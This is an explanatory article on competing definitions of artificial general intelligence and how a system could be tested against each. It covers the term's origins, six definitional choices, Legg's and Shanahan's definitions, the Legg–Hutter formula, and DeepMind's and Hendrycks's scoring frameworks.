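# Definitions of artificial general intelligence: how to judge whether a system meets each one

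## Where the term came from and what a definition must settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with a broad, roughly human-like range of abilities, as opposed to a system for one job, such as playing chess or translating text. Researchers and companies agree on roughly this much, but they disagree about how broad the range must be, how well the system must perform within it, and whom to compare it with. The same system can therefore be AGI by one definition but not by another.

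A weaker system can pass as AGI while a stronger one fails if the two are judged by different standards. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), by Google vice president Agüera y Arcas and Stanford computer scientist Norvig, concluded from that year's chatbots that the most important parts of AGI already existed. Two years later, a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, scored a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5, on ten areas of human cognition and put it at 57% of AGI (Fortune, 2026).

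Five definitions cover most of the disagreement:

- Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, described AGI in 2001 as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, where a cognitive task is one that needs no physical action beyond exchanging information.
- Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London wrote in 2015 of AI that is not specialised for particular tasks but "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human".
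- OpenAI has defined AGI since 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Another DeepMind co-founder, Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, proposed to test whether an AI can multiply $100,000 of seed money by ten, and gave the name artificial capable intelligence (ACI) to AI that completes complex, many-step goals in the world with little oversight.
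- Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that generality, meaning the width of the range of tasks a system can do, is the key property, and that large language models had achieved it.

The wording for Legg and Shanahan comes from *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), in which researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, review nine definitions. Suleyman's entry differs from the others because it describes ACI rather than AGI. He thought the industry paid too much attention to AGI, which he considered distant, and according to Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*, he offered ACI as the nearer and more useful goal. His test is included here because people use it to argue about the same systems.

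### From a paper on war to a company mission

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for a Foresight conference on molecular nanotechnology. He argued that machines able to assemble goods molecule by molecule, or factories that advanced AI runs without people, would make a standoff between equal powers unstable, because whoever started an arms build-up first could be far ahead within days, so each side would feel pressed to move early.

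Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include managing a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. Under this definition, the systems must be able to replace human workers and soldiers. Gubrud wrote it two decades before OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work.

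His paper seems to have had little influence on how others used the words. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg also co-authored, Legg came up with the same phrase in 2001 without knowing of the earlier paper. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, to whom Legg suggested it, remembers "2002 or so". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and had no good title. Goertzel thought the working title, "Real AI", was too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense, as he put it in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel accepted it without much enthusiasm as the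 best on offer.

The book's own definition differs from Legg's one-line version. It describes systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were built. Legg's wording, "the cognitive tasks that people can typically do", does not include self-understanding, autonomy or learning. So the people who launched the term were already using it in more than one sense.

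For some years a small group of researchers championed the term. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes them as having come through the AI winter of the 1990s, a slump in the field when, according to Goertzel, anyone who talked about building thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". By 2009 the group had its own conference, where Goertzel finally met Gubrud. The group's members expected machines to surpass human ability.

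Companies then adopted the term, and OpenAI made AGI its mission. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* reported the company's charter in April 2018. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the company's principles and kept the aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity, but did not define AGI. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg and Suleyman, uses the term for a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. This is a much more demanding standard than Legg's "typically". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that when the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI spoke of AGI's arrival in September 2026, neither specified a definition, test or threshold. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues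 (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call the result an illusion of consensus, because the familiar word leads people to assume a shared meaning that does not exist.

### Six choices

Anyone who defines AGI must settle six questions or leave them to the reader: which tasks count, which people to compare the system with, where to set the threshold, whether the system must already perform the tasks or only be able to learn them, whether ability is enough or the system must be in use, and how far it must work without human direction.

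A definition must first settle which tasks count. Legg's wording covers cognitive tasks. In making a birthday cake, these include finding a recipe, scaling it up for twelve guests and writing the shopping list, but not beating the eggs. A system that does all the planning is therefore not marked down for being unable to hold a whisk. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, includes physical work. Morris and colleagues report that one of his five tests is competent cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. OpenAI's wording selects tasks by economic value. On its face, it includes plumbing but excludes consoling a friend, which hardly anyone does for pay.

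A definition must also specify the reference group, the people with whom the system is compared. Tax software may fill in a return better than most adults but worse than most accountants, so whether it performs at human level depends on the group chosen. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so they would judge a system's English prose against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The two groups should give similar answers for common skills but different ones for rare skills. A system that reads X-rays poorly by a radiologist's standards could still beat nearly everyone in a general sample.

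A threshold sets how well a system must do on a task and on how many tasks it must do that well. A driving test forgives a few small faults but fails a candidate for a single dangerous one. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, uses the word "most", so a system can be hopeless at a large minority of jobs and still qualify. Burnell and colleagues prefer a profile across ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention, and treat a score below the human median on even one of them as a sign of significant weakness. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in the spring of 2026 that AGI had been achieved, used a different kind of threshold. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, his working definition was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

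Shanahan's definition is about whether a system can learn new tasks, while most of the others are about what it can already do. "Learning" can refer to two abilities. In-context learning means picking up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the model. Continual learning means gaining new skills after training and keeping them across separate uses. Shanahan's definition leaves open which of the two would be enough. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count in-context learning as an especially meaningful sign of generality.

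Morris and colleagues argue that demonstrating a system can do the tasks should suffice, without deployment, since laws, ethical worries or public dislike may keep a capable system out of use for years. They think OpenAI's economic wording implies a need for deployment, because only a system in use produces economic value. Evidence from use is still valuable, because workplaces present tasks that no test designer thought of. Burnell and colleagues, who focus on laboratory tests, insist that such tests cannot replace trials of a system in the workflow it will actually serve. One can accept that and still treat deployment as evidence of ability rather than as a condition of the definition.

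The last choice is how much autonomy to require. OpenAI asks for "highly autonomous" systems and Suleyman for minimal human intervention. Autonomy matters because a system that needs approval at every step saves its user little or no time. But counting interventions is a poor way to measure it, because a capable system should sometimes ask for help, and one that never asks may be failing to notice its own mistakes. Morris and colleagues regard metacognition, the ability to know and steer one's own thinking, as a prerequisite for generality, and they count knowing when to ask a person for help as part of it.

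### Generality and performance

Much of the disagreement over AGI comes from confusing generality, the range of tasks a system can do, with performance, how well it does them. Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for everything else, with the first large language models, which could barely write a good paragraph but could be asked about almost anything. Judging which is closer to AGI requires first deciding how much weight to give each quality.

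Agüera y Arcas and Norvig put most weight on generality. They compare the later improvement of models to that of computers since the ENIAC of 1945, which was slow and unreliable but still a general-purpose computer. Morris and colleagues object that a model which can write code or do mathematics, but does not reliably get it right, has breadth without enough depth. The levels that Google DeepMind proposed therefore grade breadth and depth separately. Both positions are coherent, but they disagree about whether AGI means a kind of machine or a standard of performance.

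Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans across a wide range of tasks. A critic who says a system isn't AGI because it can't outthink the best living physicist is requiring higher performance but no more generality, and few humans would meet that standard.

Generality also has several meanings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data a system can take in, and success on material absent from its training. A model that handles fifty languages only in writing covers more languages, but fewer types of data, than a model that handles English as text, speech and video. Goertzel accepted early on that "general" was too strong a word, since every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. One system can still be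 more general than another, so a definition has to say how much generality is enough.

### Consciousness and human-like workings

None of the five definitions mentions consciousness. "Strong AI", by contrast, is the philosopher John Searle's term for the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things, which he set out in 1980 in order to attack it. Suppose two programs give the same answers to every question, but only one has understanding. That difference is what matters to Searle, but the programs are equivalent under Legg's or OpenAI's definition because they do the same tasks equally well. Goertzel rejected "strong AI" as a title for his book partly for this reason, although the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil was already using it for roughly what Goertzel had in mind. Goertzel's other reason was that the term implied existing systems were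 "weak", an odd word for a program that could beat the world's best chess players.

The practical reason to leave consciousness out is that nobody knows how to test for it. Asking the system doesn't settle the question because, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig note, developers had trained ChatGPT and Google's Bard to answer that they were not conscious, and listeners believe the answer they already favoured. Their stronger point is that no finding about consciousness would change a system's measured competence at any task. Suleyman likewise wants his own test to show whether a machine can make a meaningful impact in the world, not "whether the machine is intelligent as such" (quoted in Information Age).

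A definition need not require human-like inner workings, for a similar reason. Morris and colleagues read Gubrud's phrase about rivalling the brain in complexity as a requirement on how the machine works, and reply that today's language models succeed without learning as people do. This reading is a little unfair to Gubrud, who immediately added that such systems need not copy the brain or be "conscious", and that what matters is whether they can replace human brains in tasks.

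This policy leaves tests as the only evidence of what a system can do, and a test result can mislead. When a person passes a law exam, others assume that she can also handle related questions the exam left out, and the assumption is usually safe because human minds work in broadly similar ways. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede that it fails for a model whose developers tuned it to that type of question. Burnell and colleagues therefore ask for secret test items, varied formats and independent checks. Morris and colleagues allow that later definitions might also consider what goes on inside a model, if researchers learn to read it.

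The table below compares the wording of the five definitions on each of the six choices. "Silent" means the wording doesn't settle that choice, whatever the author may believe.

| Choice | Legg (2001) | Shanahan (2015) | OpenAI (2018) | Suleyman (2023) | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks | Cognitive tasks that people can typically do | As broad a range as a human's; no limit to cognitive tasks | Economically valuable work | Complex, many-step goals; in the test, an online business | Information tasks that humans can do, that fit into natural language and that have measurable results |
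| Which people | "People"; silent on which | "A human"; silent on which | "Humans"; silent on which | Silent; the measure is money | Silent; humans only mark out the range of tasks |
| Threshold | Able to do the tasks; silent on how well | Equal breadth; silent on how well | Better than humans at "most" of the work | $100,000 becomes $1 million | "Competently", at "pretty much any" such task; no score |
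| Performing or learning | Performing; silent on learning | Learning | Performing; silent on learning | Performing; silent on learning | Performing, including new tasks learned from the prompt |
| Ability or deployment | Ability | Ability | Silent | Real dealings with manufacturers and customers during the test | Ability |
| Autonomy | Silent | Silent | "Highly autonomous" | Minimal human intervention | Silent |

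## Legg: human-level performance on cognitive tasks

Legg has worded his definition differently over the years, and the small changes affect which systems would qualify. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he described AGI as a machine able to do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do, possibly more". In a post on X that Marcus discusses in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, he required "better than typical human performance" on "virtually all" such tasks. The latest of these wordings is from December 2025, when he said on Google DeepMind's podcast that AGI, or "minimal AGI", is an agent able to "at least do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do".

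The word "typically" limits the tasks to those most people can do, such as summarising a letter, noticing that a friend is upset, or remembering what somebody said the day before. Proving a new theorem isn't required, because most people can't do it. A system could therefore solve research problems in mathematics and still fail to meet Legg's definition because it forgets every conversation once it ends.

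The version on X sets a standard for each task, whereas the two podcast wordings require only that the machine can do it. The version on X also allows a few failures. A system that writes passable but dull letters can do the task without beating a typical writer. Marcus called the post a subtle redefinition that "dramatically moves the goal posts" from what he and Legg had publicly discussed the year before. He is right that the wordings aren't interchangeable, but this one is stricter about quality and more lenient about how many tasks the system must do, so it doesn't simply make AGI easier to reach.

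Even the strictest wording leaves a tester with decisions to make. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that "better than the average human" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. An office worker will do better with a spreadsheet and an afternoon than with a pencil and five minutes, so a comparison with people means little until the tester has fixed the tools, the time and the number of attempts.

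### Minimal and full AGI

Legg now distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as creating a new scientific theory or a symphony. He places superintelligence beyond full AGI. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later.

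The two kinds differ mainly in whom the system has to match. Minimal AGI has to match ordinary people, while full AGI has to match the best that anyone has done in every field, which no single person could manage. Legg's forecast of AGI by 2028 is about minimal AGI, so it doesn't predict a machine that rivals Einstein by then.

Legg also proposed a test. The system must first pass a comprehensive suite of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people then spend months looking for weak points, with full access to every detail of the system. If they find none, the system qualifies. The search is needed because no suite can include everything people do, and developers can train a system for the tasks it does include. The teams would need to agree beforehand which failures count. People have odd weaknesses too, such as falling for optical illusions, so a failure should count only if most people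 can do the task. Because the search takes months, the developer might well replace the system before the search ends.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg's other well-known account of intelligence makes no reference to humans. He developed it with Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor. They had collected some seventy definitions of intelligence from psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers, and they condensed these into the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they expressed the idea as a formula:

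Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, which could be a program, a person or anything else that chooses actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, meaning any world that a computer program could simulate and in which the agent acts, observes and receives rewards. A game of noughts and crosses is a simple one.
- V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in that environment, which is the average total it would collect over many attempts. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which this total lies between 0 and 1.
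- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ is the instruction to add up the weighted rewards, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, which is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A specialist performs perfectly in the simplest and is useless in the others, while a generalist performs fairly well in all three.

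| | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | |
| Specialist's reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist's reward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |

The generalist wins narrowly. If it had earned 0.5 in each environment, its total would have been 0.4375 and the specialist would have won. Breadth raises a system's score under this formula, but a system can score well without it because the simplest environments get so much of the weight.

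Nobody can calculate the real total, because no program can compute K. Suppose one could. A second program could then go through all possible environments in order, use the first program to find the K of each, and stop at the first environment with a K above one million bits. This second program would be short, since it needs only the first program, a loop and the number one million. (If the first program were very long, the programmer could pick a larger number.) But it would produce an environment that, by the definition of K, no program shorter than a million bits can produce. This contradiction means the first program cannot exist. In practice, one can find a short program for an environment but can't in general prove that no shorter one produces it.

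K also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure program length. An environment that takes three bits to describe in one language may take four in another. If that happened to the third environment in the example, its weight would fall to 0.0625 and the generalist's total to 0.4875, so the specialist would win although neither agent had changed. For any environment, the difference in K between two languages is at most the length of a translator from one to the other, but a difference of only ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable agent there is a reference machine by which it scores almost the maximum. A ranking by this measure therefore depends on a choice of language that the formula does not specify.

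In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness built a rough approximation that generates environments from random short programs and can rank simple learning agents. But even an exact version would be of little use for judging minimal AGI. An environment with landlords, letters and upset friends presumably takes a very long program to describe, so the tasks that people typically do would have almost no weight. The formula also has no threshold, so it can rank agents but can't establish that any of them is general enough.

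A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the heading *Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals*, objects instead that Legg defines intelligence by behaviour alone. The commenter would prefer a definition based on cognitive processes, such as planning and abstraction, but thinks behavioural terms were a good start when researchers were more reluctant to discuss AGI. Legg's more recent work goes some way towards such a definition, since it sorts tests by mental process.

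### DeepMind's protocol

The framework that Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, published in March 2026 is the most detailed plan for testing a system against the human-level definition. It divides cognition into ten faculties:

- Perception: taking in images, sounds and text.
- Generation: producing text, speech and actions, such as mouse movements.
- Attention: concentrating on what matters and noticing when something changes.
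- Learning: acquiring knowledge and skills through experience, study or instruction.
- Memory: keeping information over time, including remembering to buy milk when one gets to the shop.
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition: knowing and steering one's own thinking.
- Executive functions: planning, holding back a wrong impulse and switching between approaches.
- Problem solving: finding solutions in a particular field, which combines several of the other faculties.
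- Social cognition: interpreting social information and responding appropriately, which also combines several.

Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using items its developers have never seen. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools, to a large sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate the system's percentile among these adults for each faculty. If it outperforms 620 of 1,000 people on reasoning tasks, it is at the 62nd percentile for reasoning. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty.

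Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten should do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks before drawing conclusions, because no sample contains the full range of human ability.

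Most people would fail to meet the second profile, even though it seems to describe a typical person. To meet it, a system must beat at least half of the sample on each of the ten faculties, though not necessarily the same half each time. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the true share is larger, but it must still be far below half. The profile is therefore closer to Legg's post on X, which describes "better than typical" performance, than to the podcast wordings, which require only that the machine can do what people do.

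Percentiles can also exaggerate small faults. Suppose 95 out of 100 adults correctly answer all twenty easy questions about a photograph. A system that gets nineteen right outperforms at most five of those adults, so it lands around the 5th percentile despite making only one mistake. For everyday tasks, testers should report the share of correct answers alongside the percentile.

It is also hard to decide what to test, because modern systems combine a model with a harness, the software that passes it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, because outsiders often can't separate the parts and because customers use the whole. They admit that if a system may search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. At a minimum, they would require that the human participants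 get the same tools as the system.

Burnell and colleagues don't apply this process to a real system. Their three example profiles are of hypothetical systems, and they explain that the necessary tests don't yet exist. There are large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests in other areas are public, so the answers may be in a model's training data. Burnell and colleagues were working with academics on private replacements. Until such tests exist, the protocol describes what would count as evidence of AGI in Legg's sense, but it can't be used to judge whether any product qualifies.

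### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides scores for real models. It defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult both in how many kinds of mental task it can do and in how well it does them. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists use to design most major intelligence tests. The theory rests on a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, for example, so psychologists treat vocabulary as part of a single broader ability.

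Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains worth 10 points each, so that 100 points, or 100%, means AGI. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
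| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Work out which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
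| Speed | React quickly to the colour of an image | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in two years. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, in which GPT-4 had scored zero, and another thirteen came from reasoning and mathematics. Three domains didn't improve. In one of them, memory retrieval, both models scored zero for avoiding invented facts. The scoring is coarse, so a model can still score zero even if it invents facts less often than its predecessor.

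In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 dates from the summer of 2025, so its 57% can't be used as a score for the much stronger models that followed. The team published descriptions of tasks that anyone can grade by hand, not an automatic test to run on new models, and it accepts that different graders may arrive at different totals.

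GPT-5's 57% isn't a score on Legg's definition either. Full marks represent a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered every domain. One question asks for the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and another for the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Most people couldn't answer either, so by Legg's standard a system shouldn't lose points for failing them. But people can typically remember a shopping list, and GPT-5 scored zero on that. Under Legg's definition, GPT-5's mathematical ability would count for less than it does in this score, and its memory failures would count for at least as much.

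The score also depends on which domains are included. GPT-5 lost seven points on speed, more than on any other domain except memory storage. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they would still measure it separately. Without speed, GPT-5 would have scored 54 out of 90, or 60% instead of 57%, and neither figure is more correct than the other.

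A larger disagreement is over what counts as memory. A model can appear to remember a project because the software around it puts earlier documents back into its context window, the text it can take in at one time, or because it looks them up with a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide a weakness. Long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and don't suffice for work that builds up over weeks. They think a real solution might be a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. Burnell and colleagues instead want to know how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism. Suppose an assistant keeps a diary file and consults it before every reply. If it reliably recalls last week's shopping list, it does what people typically do, and nothing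 in Legg's definition counts against using a diary. But if it can store facts and not skills, it will fail at tasks that people learn by practice, and the objection from Hendrycks and colleagues will then apply to its performance as well as its method.

### Averages and profiles

A total across ten domains can be high even if one essential ability is missing. A system that scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in memory storage averages 81%, the same as a system that scores 81% in every domain. The second system could work as an assistant for months, but the first would need to be briefed again every day. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% on their own score and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

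Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to repair the total instead. His criticism is that an ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, whereas in a working mind the abilities depend on each other. Reasoning, for example, needs working memory. He therefore uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

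Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0, where the formula is undefined, mathematicians use its limit, the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, in which low scores count for even more. As p approaches −∞, the result approaches the lowest single score.

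Take a system with 90% in nine domains and 10% in the tenth. Its ordinary average is 82%, its geometric mean about 72% and its harmonic mean 50%. A system with 82% in every domain gets 82% each time. The more uneven the profile, the faster the result falls as p decreases. To avoid choosing a single value, Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7% by this method and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (He started from a total for GPT-5 one point above the published 57%.)

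The method shows how much GPT-5's total depended on its best domains. But the 24% figure is less reliable than it looks. A geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero, and GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which is why GPT-5 gets a geometric mean of 16% and not 0%. A number a thousand times smaller would have given about 8%. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30% would raise its ordinary average by only three points, to 60%, but would raise its geometric mean to about 54%.

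Fourati supports his measure by noting that its results are close to the models' scores on hard reasoning tests. The measure gives GPT-5 a score of 24%, near the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. It gives GPT-4 a score of 7%, near the 6% that GPT-4 scored on another test. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are different quantities, and two models are too few to establish a pattern.

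Some domains may also not be essential. A blind lawyer clearly has general intelligence, but a strict geometric mean would give her a total of zero because she would score zero for visual processing. An inability to form lasting memories is far more disabling, because it affects almost everything else a person does. A formula that treats all ten domains alike cannot reflect that difference. A profile lets readers see which ability is missing and judge how much that matters for the system's purpose.

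Profiles also make it harder to claim too much. Aguilera Briones found that the argument that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks succeeds only if one counts performance on tasks and ignores the gaps. The phrase "well-educated adult" echoes the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, but that standard requires competence in all ten domains, not just on many tasks. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself. His sources date from 2024 and 2025, so his conclusion applies to the systems of that period.

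### Whether human tests work for machines

Burnell and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both borrow from the study of human minds, but a test that measures an ability in people may measure something else in a machine. Psychologists ask people to repeat a list of digits to see how much they can hold in mind. A language model has the whole list in its prompt, so repeating it is closer to copying. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 full marks for working memory with text, although GPT-5 was much better at handling long documents. They explain that the improvement shows up in the reading score instead, which means the working-memory test missed it.

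A second version of the objection concerns what testers may infer from a good score. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the literature on human testing, which already defines it in terms of g, the general factor. This is a statistical summary of the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. Because of this pattern, a person's exam result is evidence about abilities the exam didn't test, but the pattern was found in people and need not hold for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research which found that many abilities of AI systems rise together with the amount of computation used in training. That is some evidence of a common factor across models, but it doesn't justify inferences about a single model. GPT-5, for example, had full marks in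 mathematics and none in memory storage, a combination that would suggest brain damage in a person.

A third version is that the tests miss something. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical hairdresser who cuts a customer's hair exactly as requested and then remarks that it looks awful. According to the post, similarly strange behaviour in language models is a sign that they lack something most people have, even if nobody can define it. Hendrycks and colleagues included social abilities but spread them over several domains, with empathy under common sense and understanding other people's beliefs under reasoning. GPT-5 got full marks on both parts. Either those questions were too easy, or the hairdresser's problem isn't a lack of ability. Burnell and colleagues allow for the second explanation by separating what a system can do from what it tends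 to do. They would measure tendencies too, but not as part of the ten faculties.

Their replies to the wider objection are mostly practical. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions to catch models that have memorised the answers. They define each ability by a task rather than a fixed set of questions, so a grader can replace a test once it stops being informative, and they treat success on any one set of questions as necessary but not sufficient. Burnell and colleagues ask for tests in varied formats, which similarly keeps a system from doing well merely because multiple-choice questions suit it. Burnell and colleagues also accept that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines may develop abilities outside the taxonomy.

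These precautions guard against flawed questions, but they don't prove that a score for "working memory" measures the same ability in a model as in a person. Legg's definition requires such proof only for some test items. Some items are things people typically do, such as recalling a shopping list or finding the warranty period in a document. A system that can do them reliably meets that part of the definition, whatever goes on inside it. Other items, such as repeating digits or sorting nonsense words, matter only as signs of a deeper ability, so they do need the proof. A test of minimal AGI should therefore rely mainly on ordinary tasks and use the artificial ones to explain failures. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how a weakness in each faculty affects a system's work in the real world.

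## Shanahan: the ability to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human

In *The Technological Singularity* (2015), Murray Shanahan described AGI as AI that isn't built for particular jobs and can learn to do as wide a variety of things as a person can. Legg's definition, by contrast, is about the tasks a system can do.

One might try to build such a system by combining many specialist programs, such as one for chess, one for translation and one for tax returns. Shanahan called the result a "multi-specialist" and didn't consider it general, as the philosophers Hasselberger and Lott recount in *Where lies the grail?* (2023). It would get stuck on any problem outside its areas of expertise, and such problems are bound to come up in a changing world. For example, the tax program couldn't handle a new kind of tax that its developers hadn't anticipated.

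### Common sense, creativity and a body

Shanahan thought a machine would need common sense and creativity to get beyond this. He used "common sense" to mean an understanding of how the everyday physical and social world works, and "creativity" to mean the ability to come up with new behaviour, invent things and find new uses for old ones. Each depends on the other. For example, a creative machine might think of propping a window open with a library book, but it would need common sense to predict what happens to the book when it rains.

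Neither quality appears in the one-line definition, so a tester doesn't need to score them separately. If Shanahan is right that broad learning requires them, a system without them will fail to learn some tasks that people learn, and a test of learning will detect those failures.

It is less clear whether the range includes physical tasks, such as riding a bicycle, which people can learn but a program without a body can't. In *The Brain and its Embodiment*, an interview he gave while writing the book, Shanahan described general intelligence as the capacity for an open-ended variety of tasks that people think demand the intellect. This would exclude most of what cycling involves. He also doubted that AI necessarily needs a robot body. A program could learn about the physical world from people's videos, pictures and text, which he called "a kind of vicarious embodiment". A tester can therefore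 limit the comparison to cognitive tasks without departing far from what Shanahan meant.

Three years after the book, in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), Shanahan again called generality the key to real intelligence, and regarded the ability to adapt to a completely new type of environment as a sign of it. In his own laboratory, he had watched DQN, DeepMind's program for learning Atari video games, move its gunship in Space Invaders about uselessly for hours before it became very good at the game. He thought it learned slowly because, unlike a person, it did not understand the game in terms of objects, movements and rules. At the time, he believed nobody was close to building human-level AI. In the 2020s he was still describing AI as lacking the common sense of a human child, which by his own account would rule out general intelligence.

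### Learning instead of performance

A system might be able to do every office job that exists on the day of its release but be unable to learn anything new. It could meet Legg's definition that day, but it would fail Shanahan's, which requires the ability to learn. Another system might know almost nothing at its release but be able to learn any of those jobs with as much practice as a person needs. It would meet Shanahan's definition before learning any of them, though it would fail Legg's at that point.

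Real language models lie somewhere in between. They have many skills at release and can also pick up new tasks from a prompt, so a good result on a familiar task could come from either ability. A model that writes a good sonnet may have learned how from thousands of sonnets in its training data. Testing the ability to learn requires tasks that the system hasn't seen before and a standard for what counts as having learned them.

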